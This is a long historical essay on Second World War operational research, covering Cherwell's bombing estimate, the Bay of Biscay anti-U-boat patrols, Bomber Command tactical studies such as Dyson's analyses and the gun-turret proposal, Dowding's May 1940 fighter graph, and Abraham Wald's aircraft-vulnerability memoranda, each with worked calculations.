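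Access probably mattered less than Cherwell's agreement with a policy the Air Staff had already chosen. The Air Staff had made a similar calculation in 1941, and had issued its directive for bombing whole urban areas in February 1942, six weeks before Cherwell wrote. On 2 April, J. W. Baker of the Air Staff wrote to his colleague Norman Bottomley that Cherwell's tonnage differed only slightly from an RAF estimate, and that 250,000 tons would be enough. The bombing offensive was being criticized in Parliament, and its defenders welcomed Cherwell's support. The air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, called the calculation "simple, clear and convincing" in a minute to Churchill of 6 April, though he attached conditions about bomber production.

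The critics also disputed less than later accounts suggest. In a minute to Cherwell on 20 April 1942, Tizard argued that the bombing policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. In a letter to Sinclair the same day, he did not object to the policy but thought it needed a much larger scale to succeed. Sinclair conceded this in his reply of 30 April and added that bombing could already make an important contribution alongside other operations, which gave a minister a reason to continue it even if he accepted all of Tizard's numbers.

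The Cabinet then asked a High Court judge, Mr Justice Singleton, to look into the competing views. Singleton reported on 20 May that he doubted Germany could withstand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held it on land. Bomber Command kept its priority.

Tizard and Blackett gave the counterintuitive advice, which the government refused. Their figures implied that bombing Germany, though strongly favoured, would achieve a fraction of what its supporters expected. Cherwell's advice was not counterintuitive to the people who received it.

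### Counting U-boats by the square mile

Coastal Command's scientists therefore had to make their case for the Bay of Biscay against a bombing offensive that already had first claim on heavy aircraft. E. J. Williams, who had worked on the depth-charge settings, set out the reasoning in two reports in March and October 1942. It became known as the *density method*:

sightings = area swept × surfaced U-boats per square mile

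area swept = aircraft speed × hours flown × effective search width

A crew that spotted every surfaced U-boat within R miles on either side would search a strip 2R miles wide. Real crews overlook some boats, and others dive before anyone sees them. The *effective* search width is the width of the narrower strip in which a perfect crew would make the same number of sightings as a real one.

The crossing area in the Bay measured about 300 miles by 120, according to Patrick Chaisson, or 36,000 square miles. If 12 U-boats are crossing at any time and each spends a quarter of its time on the surface, three are on the surface at once, or one for every 12,000 square miles. Aircraft that fly 1,000 hours in a month at 120 miles an hour, with an effective search width of one mile, sweep 120,000 square miles and should make 10 sightings. These numbers are invented but roughly realistic. In April 1943,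 Operation Enclose II produced 11 sightings in 980 hours.

Suppose the same amount of flying yields only five sightings the next month. Either the search width has halved, perhaps because the Germans have a receiver that warns them of radar, or the boats are spending half as long on the surface. The scientists could not tell which from the formula, so they needed a separate estimate of the number of U-boats. The Admiralty supplied it from radio direction-finding and other intelligence, and it was at times accurate to within about 20 per cent. For Enclose II, the estimate was 28 boats crossing, and the true number was 25.

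Williams calculated that aircraft in the Bay were already attacking each U-boat about four times a year, and that making the attacks 10 per cent more efficient would be enough to stop the boats operating. This claim is plausible only if "10 per cent more efficient" means ten more kills per hundred attacks, in which case four attacks a year would sink about a third of the boats. Williams then worked out the force needed to attack each boat an average of once per crossing. If attacks fell at random, that force would still have left about 37 per cent of crossings unattacked (e^−1, from the Poisson distribution).

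### Slessor and the slide rule

By early 1943 the ORS predicted that the Bay would be decisive for the whole U-boat campaign. Stephen Raushenbush, an American economist who, according to Weapons and Warfare, had little previous interest in military tactics, drew up a similar plan for the US Navy. Both plans called for 260 aircraft, and the Admiralty asked for 190 heavy bombers in addition to those Coastal Command already had.

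The proposal reached the committee on anti-U-boat warfare in late March. According to Weapons and Warfare, Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, objected to moving bombers on the strength of "a theoretical calculation". Air Marshal Slessor, who had just taken over Coastal Command and would have received the aircraft, objected even more strongly. He had seen the paper only the day before, and called it "slide-rule strategy of the worst kind". Slessor later wrote that nobody could forecast a battle or choose the weapons for it "by doing sums", because no formula could include courage or skill.

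Accounts differ about who made the decision. The official history attributes it to Slessor, who strengthened the Bay patrols without taking aircraft from convoy cover or the bombing of Germany. Weapons and Warfare attributes it to Churchill. Either way, the government accepted the aim but withheld most of the aircraft. Slessor soon changed his mind and drafted a telegram asking Washington for 72 aircraft, but the Americans replied that the surplus they had predicted did not exist. The offensive began on 13 April with 131 aircraft, half the planned number.

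Slessor was inconsistent on this subject. His paper for the committee, on convoy cover and the Bay, contained many calculations. He told the committee in late May that events had proved Raushenbush's calculations right, and in 1946 he gave the scientists much of the credit for the victory. In his memoirs, ten years later, he returned to his original complaint.

The complaint also concerned the wrong part of the forecast. Williams had taken his figures from the results of real crews, so they already reflected the crews' usual courage and skill. The forecast was more vulnerable to a change in German methods. The planners had considered this, and the Admiralty had given separate figures of 175 extra aircraft if the U-boats could detect the newest British radar and 55 if they could not. But the two changes that mattered most that summer did not involve radar detection.

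### What happened in the Bay

On 27 April, after repeated reports of aircraft surprising its boats at night, the German command ordered them to stay submerged after dark, surface by day, and fight back with their guns if aircraft found them. Between May and the first week of August, Allied aircraft sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22, including some attacked by aircraft from Gibraltar and North Africa. The share of daytime sightings that ended in a kill rose from 9 to about 20 per cent.

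On 5 August the boats went back to crossing submerged by day. In the rest of that month, 32 crossed without loss. Aircraft sank two of the 60 that crossed in September and one of the 70 in October. Opponents of the offensive had warned that the Germans could defeat it by sailing in groups, using radar decoys or sending more fighters. Coastal Command coped with all of these, but the return to submerged crossings nearly ended the sinkings.

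The official history concludes that the summer's results "fully justified" the scientists' contention that the patrols should continue. In March the scientists had made a broader claim, that the Bay would be decisive, but the convoys' own escorts and aircraft had largely defeated the U-boats before the Bay patrols produced their big results. From January to April, U-boats sank 28,000 tons of shipping for every boat they lost. In the second half of April the figure fell to 5,000, and in May they withdrew from the Atlantic convoy routes. By the end of April the enlarged Bay patrols had sunk just one boat. They had made 22 attacks on 81 crossings, about a quarter of the rate that Williams had wanted from a larger force.

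The same figures show that sinking a boat in the Bay saved much less shipping by then. Tonnage sunk per boat lost is roughly what an average boat would go on to sink before its own destruction. Sinking a boat in the Bay therefore saved about 28,000 tons, or five ships, early in 1943, but only about one ship at the late April rate. The 28 boats sunk that summer would represent 140 ships saved at the earlier rate and fewer than 30 at the later one, though the later rate is uncertain because it is based on only two weeks in April.

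The offensive also did not succeed in the way its planners expected. They had counted on radar and searchlights at night, but night searches were never as efficient as the ORS had predicted, and most of the U-boat kills came in daylight because of a German mistake. The patrols helped provoke that mistake. They also slowed U-boats by forcing them to submerge, which left less time for hunting ships.

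In *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, McCue (1990) tested the wartime analysis against the war diary of the German commander, Admiral Dönitz. In 1943 the analysts had not realised that the boats were spending less time on the surface, so they underestimated the number of boats in the Bay and overestimated the number on the surface at any one moment. The density formula could not resolve this ambiguity by itself. McCue also found that the wartime conclusions about new equipment and tactics held after he adjusted for the seasons. The British had tended to introduce their innovations in spring, when longer days would have improved the results anyway. He judged the Bay campaign worth the aircraft it diverted, and elsewhere called the scientists' predictions about it "more correct than not". That seems right about the advice to keep the patrols going, but too generous about the prediction that they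 would decide the campaign.

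## What Bomber Command accepted, delayed and never considered

Bomber Command kept most of the heavy aircraft that were wanted for the Atlantic campaign. Its Operational Research Section had the task of getting the most "bombs on target per aircraft lost". *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* (Wakelam, 2011) takes that phrase from a history by Basil Dickins, the section's head. The command usually lost about 5 per cent of the aircraft it sent on a major raid, and a crew had to fly 30 operations to complete a tour. At that rate only about one crew in five would finish (0.95³⁰ is 0.21).

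### Flying straight through the guns

Crews flying through anti-aircraft fire weaved, changing course and height, the latter by up to 1,000 feet, because a swerving aircraft seemed harder to hit. Army scientists tested this in October 1942, with members of the Bomber Command section watching, and found the chance of a hit was roughly the same whether or not the aircraft weaved. This was probably because guns defending a city against hundreds of bombers often filled a patch of sky with shells, so a pilot was as likely to swerve into a burst as out of one.

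Weaving also spoiled the aim, and a crew that missed the target might have to fly over it again. Suppose each pass over the guns carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction, whether or not the pilot weaves. If weaving makes half the crews fly a second pass, the average risk across all crews rises to about 1.5 per cent.

Harris had asked for the enquiry because he was worried about poor bombing and already doubted that evasive action worked. On 5 May 1943 he told all his groups that evasive action was meaningless over a heavily defended target. A tactical memorandum later that month explained the reasoning to crews and made an exception for aircraft caught in searchlights. Harris adopted the advice promptly, but it was much less counterintuitive to him than to the crews.

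The order also suited Harris's wish for more accurate bombing. In *La recherche opérationnelle au Bomber Command pendant la Seconde Guerre mondiale*, a thesis based on the section's files, Bissonnette (2015) objects that flying straight helped the offensive at great risk to the crews. The army's trials weaken this objection because they suggested that weaving did not protect the crews.

Crews seem to have disregarded the advice against evasive action except over the target. Freeman Dyson, who joined Bomber Command's Operational Research Section in July 1943, recalls in *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that bombers never flew straight and level except on the bombing run. In December 1943 the section still estimated that ending all evasive action would cut the risk of collision by more than two-thirds.

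### Crowding the bombers together, then dividing them

Collisions mattered because the section had advised packing the bombers closer together since its first months. German ground controllers used radar to guide each night fighter to a single bomber, so a sector could deal with only a few bombers at a time, and most of those that crossed it together would get through. The scientists recommended that at least 50 aircraft an hour reach the target on dark nights and 80 when the moon was high. Headquarters ordered this "with some trepidation", according to the Air Ministry's history, although by the end of the war the rate was ten times higher. An analysis in April 1943 supported the advice, showing that fighters near the target intercepted stragglers three to four times as often as bombers that kept with the rest.

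Crews disliked flying in this procession of bombers, which they called the stream, because they often saw another bomber nearly hit them and almost never saw a fighter. Reuben Smeed, who led the section's work on losses, thought fighters were the greater danger and assigned Dyson to check.

Dyson could not trust reports of collisions over Germany, because a single bomber exploding and breaking in half looked much the same. He relied instead on the count of seven bombers that had collided there and returned. In collisions over England, fatal cases outnumbered the others by three to one. If the same ratio held over Germany, there had been 21 fatal collisions, which would have destroyed 42 aircraft in about 60,000 sorties, or 0.07 per cent. Even if the true figure was several times higher, collisions were a small part of a 5 per cent loss rate. The section reported collision losses of no more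 than 0.2 per cent of sorties, and on that evidence Harris ordered the streams to close up. Later, when large streams flew over territory the Allies had captured, the section could study collisions more directly. It concluded that collisions had never caused losses above 0.25 per cent of sorties and advised against spreading the bombers out. The command kept the streams concentrated until the end of the war.

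In July 1943 the bombers began dropping Window, strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Controllers could no longer follow individual bombers, so they sent fighters into the bomber stream to find their own targets. A long stream heading for one city now helped the fighters, because a pilot who found any part of it could attack one bomber after another.

The section proposed dividing the force into several smaller, compact streams that would attack different targets or approach one target by widely separated routes. The streams had to be compact because spreading the bombers out would have made them easy targets again for fighters directed from the ground. The scientists also wanted more diversions and an end to the flares that marked the route, because they thought the flares helped the Germans more than the bombers.

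According to the Air Ministry, headquarters saw the value of the new tactics but wanted to be sure that the old ones had stopped working. Harris ordered the change early in 1944, after several heavy losses. The section itself admitted in a memorandum of 9 January that smaller attacks might do less damage per ton of bombs, which was a reason to wait. But the command already had some evidence that dividing its bombers worked. On 18 November 1943 it sent one force to Berlin and another to Mannheim. Most of the German fighters went to Mannheim, and only 9 of the 444 bombers on the Berlin raid failed to return.

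Wakelam found a much quicker case in the headquarters files. Dickins submitted a study of tactics on 10 February 1944, and a committee endorsed it. On 25 February Harris wrote, "I agree. Most of this has already been in our minds". The groups approved, and headquarters issued the new tactics on 22 March.

Both accounts can be true, because the official history says that the section had been worried "for a long time" before the change. It is harder to establish how long Harris himself delayed, because the January memorandum was internal and the section generally kept such papers to itself. The scientists also left the movements of the German fighters off their maps of each night's raid. The official history says that the cause of the rising losses would probably have been clear sooner if the maps had shown them.

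Even after agreeing to the advice, the command did not follow it consistently, and it flew two of its worst raids without the new tactics. On 24 March it sent 791 bombers to Berlin and lost 72. On 30 March it sent 795 to Nuremberg and lost 95. The Nuremberg route had a straight leg of about 250 miles that passed close to two beacons where German fighters assembled, and there were no diversions. At the usual loss rate of 5 per cent, the command would have lost about 80 aircraft in the two raids instead of 167, though nobody knows how many of the additional losses the new tactics would have prevented.

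Losses fell steadily on other raids. By June Harris was approving a plan to send 300 aircraft to the Ruhr in six separate waves. The new tactics probably helped, but the fall in losses does not show clearly how much, because that summer the command flew mostly in support of the invasion of France, and losing France then weakened the German fighter defences.

### The dispute over crew experience

Bomber Command told its crews that their chances would improve once they had survived the first few operations. The section studied this belief twice, with opposite results.

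After heavy losses of Halifax bombers in the autumn of 1942, analysts counted the introductory trips that missing pilots had made, either as second pilot or on easier operations for beginners. Pilots with fewer than three such trips had lasted an average of about two operations against main targets, while those with six had lasted about eight. In response, Bomber Command required Halifax pilots to make practice flights, two or three trips as second pilot, and two minelaying operations before captaining a bomber on a major raid.

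The study compared only pilots who had gone missing, so it could not show how often either group was shot down per sortie. Suppose the risk of being shot down is 5 per cent on every operation, whatever the pilot's preparation. One group of pilots has just arrived and has had time for at most three operations each, while the other arrived earlier and has had time for up to 18. Among those shot down, the average number of operations will be about two in the first group and about eight in the second.

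| | Recent arrivals | Earlier arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on each operation | 5% | 5% |
| Most operations possible so far | 3 | 18 |
| Average operations flown by those shot down | 2.0 | 8.1 |

This would have produced the section's result if squadrons short of pilots had been cutting the preparation of their newest arrivals, but it is not known whether they had. The proper comparison was between losses per sortie for all pilots with little preparation and losses per sortie for all those with more.

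Dyson's later study made such a comparison, using a method he had devised to test Monica, a radar that warned of aircraft approaching from behind. A simple comparison of loss rates would have been misleading because the command had fitted Monica more often to Halifaxes, which usually had higher loss rates, and had sent Halifaxes on less dangerous raids. Dyson therefore compared only aircraft of the same type on the same raid, then added up the results from many raids.

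For each raid and type of aircraft,

expected losses among experienced crews = total losses × (experienced crews ÷ all crews)

Dyson calculated how many experienced crews Bomber Command would expect to lose on each raid if experience made no difference. If 200 Lancasters attacked Berlin, 50 of them with experienced crews, and 12 were shot down, the expected loss was three experienced crews. He subtracted expected losses from actual losses, added the differences over all the raids, and compared the total with the variation that chance would produce. He found that experienced and novice crews were dying at the same rate.

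This was a much better design, but Dyson gives no numbers, so it is uncertain how large a benefit he could have missed. With 50 raids like the one above, the expected losses among experienced crews would be 150, and chance would typically move the total by about ten either way. He could easily have missed a 10 per cent reduction in risk, but would probably have detected one of 25 per cent. A likely bias strengthens the result, because experienced crews had survived earlier operations and so probably included more than their share of good pilots. They should have done better even if flying operations had taught them nothing.

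The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. The Halifax study concerned preparation before a pilot's first major raid in 1942, and Dyson's concerned experience gained on raids a year or more later. By then German night fighters were using upward-firing guns, known as *Schräge Musik*, to attack from below, where bomber crews could not see them. A pilot can learn from experience only if he gets some warning, so introductory trips may have helped in 1942 even if later experience did not.

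Bomber Command acted on the weaker Halifax study but never accepted Dyson's stronger one. The Halifax study called for extra training, which took little effort and would do no harm if the analysts were wrong. Dyson's study gave commanders nothing to act on, and accepting it would have undermined a belief that helped crews keep flying. Dyson blamed the section, and himself in particular, for not investigating why good and bad crews were being killed alike. An investigation might have revealed the upward-firing guns in time to counter them.

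### The proposal to remove the gun turrets

Dyson and Smeed thought the same evidence showed that the bombers' guns were useless. They wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber and cut the crew from seven to five. By Dyson's account, the bombers would have flown 50 miles an hour faster and spent much less time over Germany. He writes that Dickins "never had the courage" to push the idea seriously with Harris. If so, Harris's own adviser held the idea back before Harris could decide on it.

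The evidence that the proposal existed comes from Dyson. The Air Ministry's account of the section's work on bomber losses does not mention it, and Bissonnette's source for it is a 2013 interview with him. The section's files do show that colleagues were asking similar questions about guns. One study compared No. 5 Group, whose gunners had adopted a policy of firing first, with No. 1 Group. It concluded that being too ready to fire had increased the risk of attack, and that a small but growing number of bombers were damaging each other. Another found that 2,000 rounds were enough for the rear turret in 99 per cent of combats, although the aircraft had room for 10,000. The scientists recommended carrying 3,000 and using the weight saved for something else.

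Bissonnette also found a memorandum by Dyson of December 1943 on how heavy protective equipment could be before it stopped being worth carrying. The answer was

E = b(x/m + y)

where b is the bomb load without the equipment, m is the loss rate without it, x is the reduction in losses it brings and y is the reduction in sorties abandoned. The main term is easy to derive. A bomber lasts 1/m sorties on average, so it delivers b/m of bombs in its lifetime. With the equipment it carries b − E and lasts 1/(m − x) sorties. The two totals are equal when E = bx/m, and anything heavier reduces the tonnage delivered.

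The same reasoning applies in reverse to guns. Suppose an armed bomber carries 8,000 pounds of bombs and the loss rate is 5 per cent per sortie. It would last 20 sorties on average and deliver 160,000 pounds. If removing the turrets, ammunition and gunners let it carry another 2,000 pounds, it would deliver the same total in 16 sorties. The loss rate could then rise to 6.25 per cent before the command delivered fewer bombs for each bomber lost, even without counting the extra speed. Each lost bomber would also carry five men instead of seven. These weights are invented, but Dickins could have used this argument to present the idea to Harris as a way to drop more bombs.

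Dyson's account leaves out several drawbacks of removing gun turrets. One is that gunners were also lookouts. Smeed interviewed airmen who had been shot down and escaped, and most of them had never seen the fighter. But his sample excluded crews who got home, and crews whose gunners saw a fighter in time were more likely to do so. 429sqn.ca's *Bomber Command Summary of Sorties and Losses 1939-45*, a compilation from published histories, lists 1,728 bombers damaged by fighters between February 1942 and May 1945, nearly all of them repairable. Some may have escaped because a gunner gave warning. A crew could have kept a lookout without a turret, but that would have reduced the saving in weight and men.

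The Germans would also have adapted. Once their pilots knew that bombers could not shoot back, they could have attacked from close behind without special guns. The command flew large daylight raids again late in the war, and unarmed bombers would have depended entirely on their escorts on those raids. Modifying thousands of aircraft also takes time. For example, the section found that only 11 per cent of airmen from missing Lancasters survived as prisoners, against 29 per cent from Halifaxes, and suggested an extra escape hatch. According to Bissonnette, this problem was probably not solved until near the end of the war.

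Britain did have a fast bomber without guns, the two-man Mosquito. Figures that Dickins compiled for the summer of 1943 imply a loss rate of about 2.3 per cent for Mosquitos and 3.5 per cent for Lancasters. But the Mosquito carried so little that it delivered only about 30 tons of bombs for each aircraft lost, against 113 for the Lancaster. Bissonnette compared the two by lives lost and found them almost even, at 6.7 airmen per 100 tons for the Mosquito and 6.2 for the Lancaster. Speed evidently helped, but a light wooden aircraft is a poor guide to how a Lancaster stripped of its guns would have done.

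The Americans came closer to trying the idea over Japan. In March 1945 Curtis LeMay, who commanded the B-29 bombers in the Mariana Islands, abandoned high-level daylight attacks. He sent the bombers at night, at 5,000 to 9,000 feet, with incendiaries and without most of their guns and ammunition. The decision was LeMay's own, so no adviser had to persuade a reluctant superior. Some of his officers objected that anti-aircraft fire at that height would destroy the force. The first raid, against Tokyo, started fires that killed perhaps 100,000 people. Of the about 300 bombers that attacked, 14 were lost, roughly the rate Bomber Command was used to.

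LeMay's success is weak evidence about whether removing turrets would have worked over Germany. He changed the altitude, the time of day, the bombs and the armament all at once, and he used the weight saved to carry more bombs, whereas Dyson wanted more speed. Japan also had few effective night fighters, but they were the main danger over Germany. The site 429sqn.ca attributes 2,278 bomber losses to fighters and 1,345 to anti-aircraft fire, with 2,072 unexplained. Dyson said in an interview for Web of Stories that bombing worked in Japan primarily because it was so sudden. The German defences had years to adjust, and by his account they had overcome Window within a month.

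Bomber Command could have run a trial to settle whether removing turrets reduced losses. It had run one for de-icing paste, which was heavy and slow to apply. Half the force had paste on the edges of the wings and control surfaces, and half had it only on the control surfaces. Losses were the same, so the command stopped putting paste on the wings. Detecting a fall in losses from 5 to 3 per cent would have taken about 1,500 sorties with turrets and 1,500 without. If the command had kept 100 bombers without turrets in service, they could have flown their 1,500 sorties in 15 raids. Harris sent 16 raids against Berlin that winter. Dyson's recollection is not enough to show that the proposal was right, but the proposal was worth a trial, and Dickins should have put it to Harris.

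### Was Harris willing to listen?

Dyson thought Dickins was the wrong man to advise Harris. Blackett was a famous scientist and former naval officer who could threaten to resign, while Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on pleasing his commander. Dickins therefore gave Harris what Dyson calls "information rather than advice", and never seriously questioned his tactics or strategy.

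Wakelam disputes this picture of Harris's headquarters, using the notes that officers wrote on the scientists' reports. In July 1942 the section reviewed 12 attacks on Essen and recommended that selected crews mark the target for the rest. The head of operations replied that the command had "proved conclusively the inefficacy of our present methods". Harris told the groups to study the report and brief their crews from it before the next attack. Early in 1943 another report criticised the selection and training of bomb aimers, and Harris had his deputy, Sir Robert Saundby, deal with the technical faults it listed.

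These notes are better evidence than Dyson's memory on whether Harris took advice about tactics, because Harris dealt with the section only through Dickins and Saundby. The February 1944 study, which came from Dickins, plainly addressed a serious question about tactics. Bissonnette complains that Wakelam often writes as an apologist for both men. Wakelam quotes Dickins's claim that headquarters always welcomed frank advice, but this is much weaker evidence than the officers' notes because it comes from Dickins himself.

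But such notes exist only for reports that reached the officers. Dyson told Bissonnette that a report's circulation depended on whether it fitted the command's priorities, and the internal memoranda support him. So an archive can show a commander responding well to everything he received, even though his adviser held back the most awkward ideas. Dyson thought that Harris "might even have listened" about the turrets.

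Dyson's account is more reliable on strategy. He told Web of Stories that the command needed someone to say its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody did. The dispute over Cherwell's forecast had taken place at a level above the section, and Harris regarded the bombing of cities as settled. The section helped him bomb them efficiently, including by working out the best mixture of explosive and incendiary bombs.

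When others challenged the strategy, Harris used the scientists' figures to defend it. On 31 December 1943 he asked Saundby for a paper on how the command could support the invasion of France, and told him to emphasise that precise bombing by heavy aircraft was generally ineffective and that railways were "an entirely unprofitable target". The section then calculated that destroying a 50-acre railway yard would take 110 sorties using Oboe, a system that guided aircraft by radio from ground stations, or well over 1,000 using the bombers' own radar. Solly Zuckerman, by then advising the invasion's air commander, disagreed, and the command was ordered to attack the yards.

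The section studied the first of these attacks, on 11 yards in March and April 1944. Bombs fell an average of 680 yards from the aiming point, and the command had sent 72 per cent more bombs than first planned. Wakelam takes this as proof that Harris was right about his crews' limits. Yet only four of the 11 yards needed another attack on important buildings. Harris's scientists had measured the inaccuracy correctly, but he was wrong to conclude from it that the targets were not worth bombing.

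## Fighters for France and armour for bombers: two famous stories checked against documents

Dyson's account of the gun turrets depends mainly on his memory. Two better-known stories about wartime analysts have similar weaknesses. In one, Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, head of Fighter Command, used a graph to persuade the War Cabinet to stop sending fighters to France in May 1940. In the other, the mathematician Abraham Wald told the military to armour its bombers where the returning aircraft had no bullet holes.

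### Dowding's graph

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and Britain soon came under pressure to send more fighters. Dowding, who was responsible for Britain's air defence, feared that the fighting in France would use up his Hurricane fighters. On 15 May he put his case to the War Cabinet in person. In the usual telling, Harold Larnder's scientists had hurriedly drawn him a graph that compared daily fighter losses with daily replacements and projected how fast the force would shrink. Dowding laid it in front of Churchill, and the Cabinet sent no more fighters.

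The calculation behind such a graph is simple:

days until the force is gone = fighters in hand ÷ (daily losses − daily replacements)

Suppose a command has 300 fighters, loses 12 a day and receives 4. It will run out in about 38 days. If losses double to 24 a day, it will run out in only 15, because replacements stay at 4 a day. A minister could easily miss this in a list of figures but would see it at once on a graph.

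The real figures were alarming enough. Dowding (1946) wrote in *Battle of Britain Despatch* that factories were making about two Hurricanes a day when the war began, and that the RAF lost 250 between 8 and 18 May 1940, or about 23 a day. Production had risen since 1939, but not nearly enough to replace these losses.

The figure of 250 cannot have been on a graph shown on 15 May, because it includes losses up to 18 May. *The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France*, a study based on British archives, gives daily losses for the Hurricanes stationed in France. They total 57 by the end of 14 May and 130 by the end of 18 May, about half of Dowding's figure. Dowding may also have counted losses among squadrons that flew over from England for the day. Even by this lower count, the units in France were losing about 11 Hurricanes a day before the Cabinet met.

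Evidence for the graph itself is thin. The paragraph on the Cabinet meeting in Dowding's 1941 despatch mentions his arguments but no graph. Larnder's section worked mainly on radar. According to the Air Ministry, the section's members had to keep continuous watch in the room where staff sorted the radar reports, although they also did other analyses for the headquarters. Larnder's accounts of the early years of operational research date from 1964 and 1984, long after the event. INFORMS knows of no history of the subject at Fighter Command apart from the Air Ministry's, so there is little to compare them with. The graph may well have existed, but whether it changed anyone's mind is much less certain.

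### What the Cabinet decided

Dowding recalled that his arguments "prevailed", and that the Cabinet decided to send no more fighters except to cover the final evacuation. The RAF historian Sebastian Cox corrects this in an introduction to the despatch. The Cabinet minutes show that Air Chief Marshal Sir Cyril Newall did most of the talking. Newall was the professional head of the RAF and the government's chief adviser on air matters, and Cox doubts that Dowding could have persuaded the Cabinet if Newall had argued for sending more fighters.

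The Cabinet also changed its mind the next day, when Dowding was absent, and decided to send the equivalent of four more squadrons, and possibly another two later. According to Cox, it was Newall who opposed this and won a compromise in which Hurricane squadrons would fly to France each morning, operate from airfields there and return to England in the evening. In *The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France*, the Cabinet instead authorised both the transfer of four squadrons and daily flights by six more, and the rapid German advance then overtook these plans. On 18 May Churchill wrote that no more fighter squadrons would leave the country "whatever the need in France".

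So the Cabinet accepted Dowding's advice, reversed that decision within a day, and then followed part of the advice. Newall deserves at least as much credit as Dowding for this partial adoption.

Dowding already believed what the graph showed. In July 1939, he had warned the Air Ministry that a plan to earmark six more squadrons for France, on top of the four already promised, would leave Britain's air defence "gravely imperilled". If the scientists drew a graph for him, it helped him argue for a conclusion he had reached ten months earlier. The ministers, however, might have found it surprising.

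### Whether Britain should have sent more fighters

People who tell the story also assume that keeping the fighters at home was right. Fighter Command's victory in the Battle of Britain that summer makes the decision look wise, but it might not have had to fight that battle if France had held out. Cox points out that sending more squadrons to France would have been the best use of British fighters if they could have stabilised the front, because it would have denied the Germans air bases there. He thinks the decision depended on whether the front could still be saved, and that Dowding's view of strategy was too narrow to judge this.

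A graph of losses and replacements could not answer it either, because it showed what the fighters cost and not what they might achieve. Suppose Britain has a 20 per cent chance of defeat if France falls and the fighters have stayed at home, and a 30 per cent chance if France falls and the fighters have been lost there. Suppose also that Britain is safe if France holds. If p is the chance that the extra fighters save France, then

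risk of defeat if Britain sends them = (1 − p) × 30 per cent

This is below 20 per cent only if p is more than one in three. The graph helps to estimate how much weaker Britain would be after losing the fighters. But p depends on the state of the French army, which Larnder's scientists could not judge.

*The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France* makes a stronger criticism, that the RAF should have had more fighters in France from the start. The German plan depended on crossing the river Meuse by the end of 13 May, and the columns heading for it were jammed on the few roads through the Ardennes. On 10 May the RAF attacked the columns with 32 Battles, which were slow light bombers. The escort was small, so the bombers flew low, and anti-aircraft fire destroyed or damaged 84 per cent of them. Another 32 went without an escort and lost ten to German fighters. On 14 May, with the Germans already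 across, the RAF sent 67 Battles to Sedan and lost 60 per cent of them. Enough fighters might have let the bombers delay the columns before they crossed the Meuse.

By the spring of 1940 the RAF had 57 fighter squadrons, only six of them in France, according to HyperWar's *Norway to Dunkirk*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's defence. But that left 51 at home, slightly below Dowding's minimum of about 52. Transferring squadrons after the battle began would also have worked badly, because the RAF lacked the transport aircraft and lorries to move their ground crews and equipment quickly.

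More fighters might well have failed to save the front. They could not have silenced the anti-aircraft guns, and bombers that flew higher to avoid the guns would have hit fewer targets. The criticism also concerns decisions made before 10 May or in the first few days of the battle. By the middle of the month, according to the same study, Dowding was right to fear that further reinforcements would weaken Britain and do little for France. His advice was probably sound when he gave it to the Cabinet, even if his earlier opposition to sending squadrons had helped cause the crisis.

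### What Wald calculated

In the usual story about Wald, set in 1943, American officers notice that returning bombers have many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they plan to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the bombers hit there have not come back. We Are The Mighty's *How the Allies saved bombers* adds that his idea was "swiftly adopted", that bombers with armoured engines returned much more often, and that such armour became standard on the B-29.

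Wald did belong to the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University in New York that did mathematical work for the American war effort. Around 1943 he wrote a series of memoranda on aircraft damage, which the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) published long after his death as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. Most of them are about how likely an aircraft is to survive a given number of hits, which is hard to estimate because nobody can count the hits on the aircraft that were lost.

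In Wald's first example, 400 aircraft go on a mission and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. If enemy fire caused all 20 losses, then 80 aircraft were hit and 60 of them came back.

The calculation assumes that each hit has the same chance of bringing an aircraft down. The first hit therefore destroys that share of the 80 aircraft hit. After subtracting those losses and the 32 aircraft that returned with one hit, the remainder must have taken a second hit. The same steps apply to each later hit. The losses add up to 20 only if the chance is 14.9 per cent.

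| Hit | Aircraft that took it | Shot down by it | Returned with no further hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 12 | 32 |
| Second | 36 | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The entries are rounded. Wald reached the same result with a single equation. Let q be the chance of surviving one hit. If 32 aircraft came back after one hit, then 32/q must have been due to receive exactly one. If 20 came back after two, then 20/q² were due to receive two, and so on. Together they make up all the aircraft that were hit:

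32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The left side is about 90 when q is 0.8 and about 72 when q is 0.9. It equals 80 when q is 0.851, the figure in Wald's memorandum. An aircraft therefore has about an 85 per cent chance of surviving each hit.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

For this example, Wald explicitly assumed that the mission was representative, so chance had not distorted the numbers, and that earlier hits did not make an aircraft easier to shoot down. The calculation also requires that enemy fire caused all the losses and that no aircraft took more than five hits, the highest number found on a survivor.

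If 5 of the 20 missing aircraft had crashed because of engine trouble without being hit, the right side of the equation would be 75 and q would rise modestly, to 0.88. The assumption about earlier hits matters more. If the first hit never brought an aircraft down but each later one had a 28 per cent chance of doing so, the 20 losses and the pattern of damage among the survivors would be the same. But the chance of surviving three hits would be 52 per cent, compared with 62 per cent if all hits were equally dangerous. Wald worked out limits on the answer for cases like this in several of the memoranda.

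Only one memorandum deals with the different parts of an aircraft, the subject of the famous story. If hits do not weaken an aircraft for later ones, then for any part

chance of surviving a hit there = q × (share of survivors' hits found there ÷ share of all hits that land there)

Wald took the second share from the part's surface area. In his example the engines make up 27 per cent of the area and the fuselage 35 per cent, the returning aircraft have 202 hits, and q is 0.85. If location made no difference to survival, about 54 of those hits would be on the engines and 70 on the fuselage. If inspectors instead find 39 and 78, the chance of surviving a hit is 61 per cent for an engine and 95 per cent for the fuselage.

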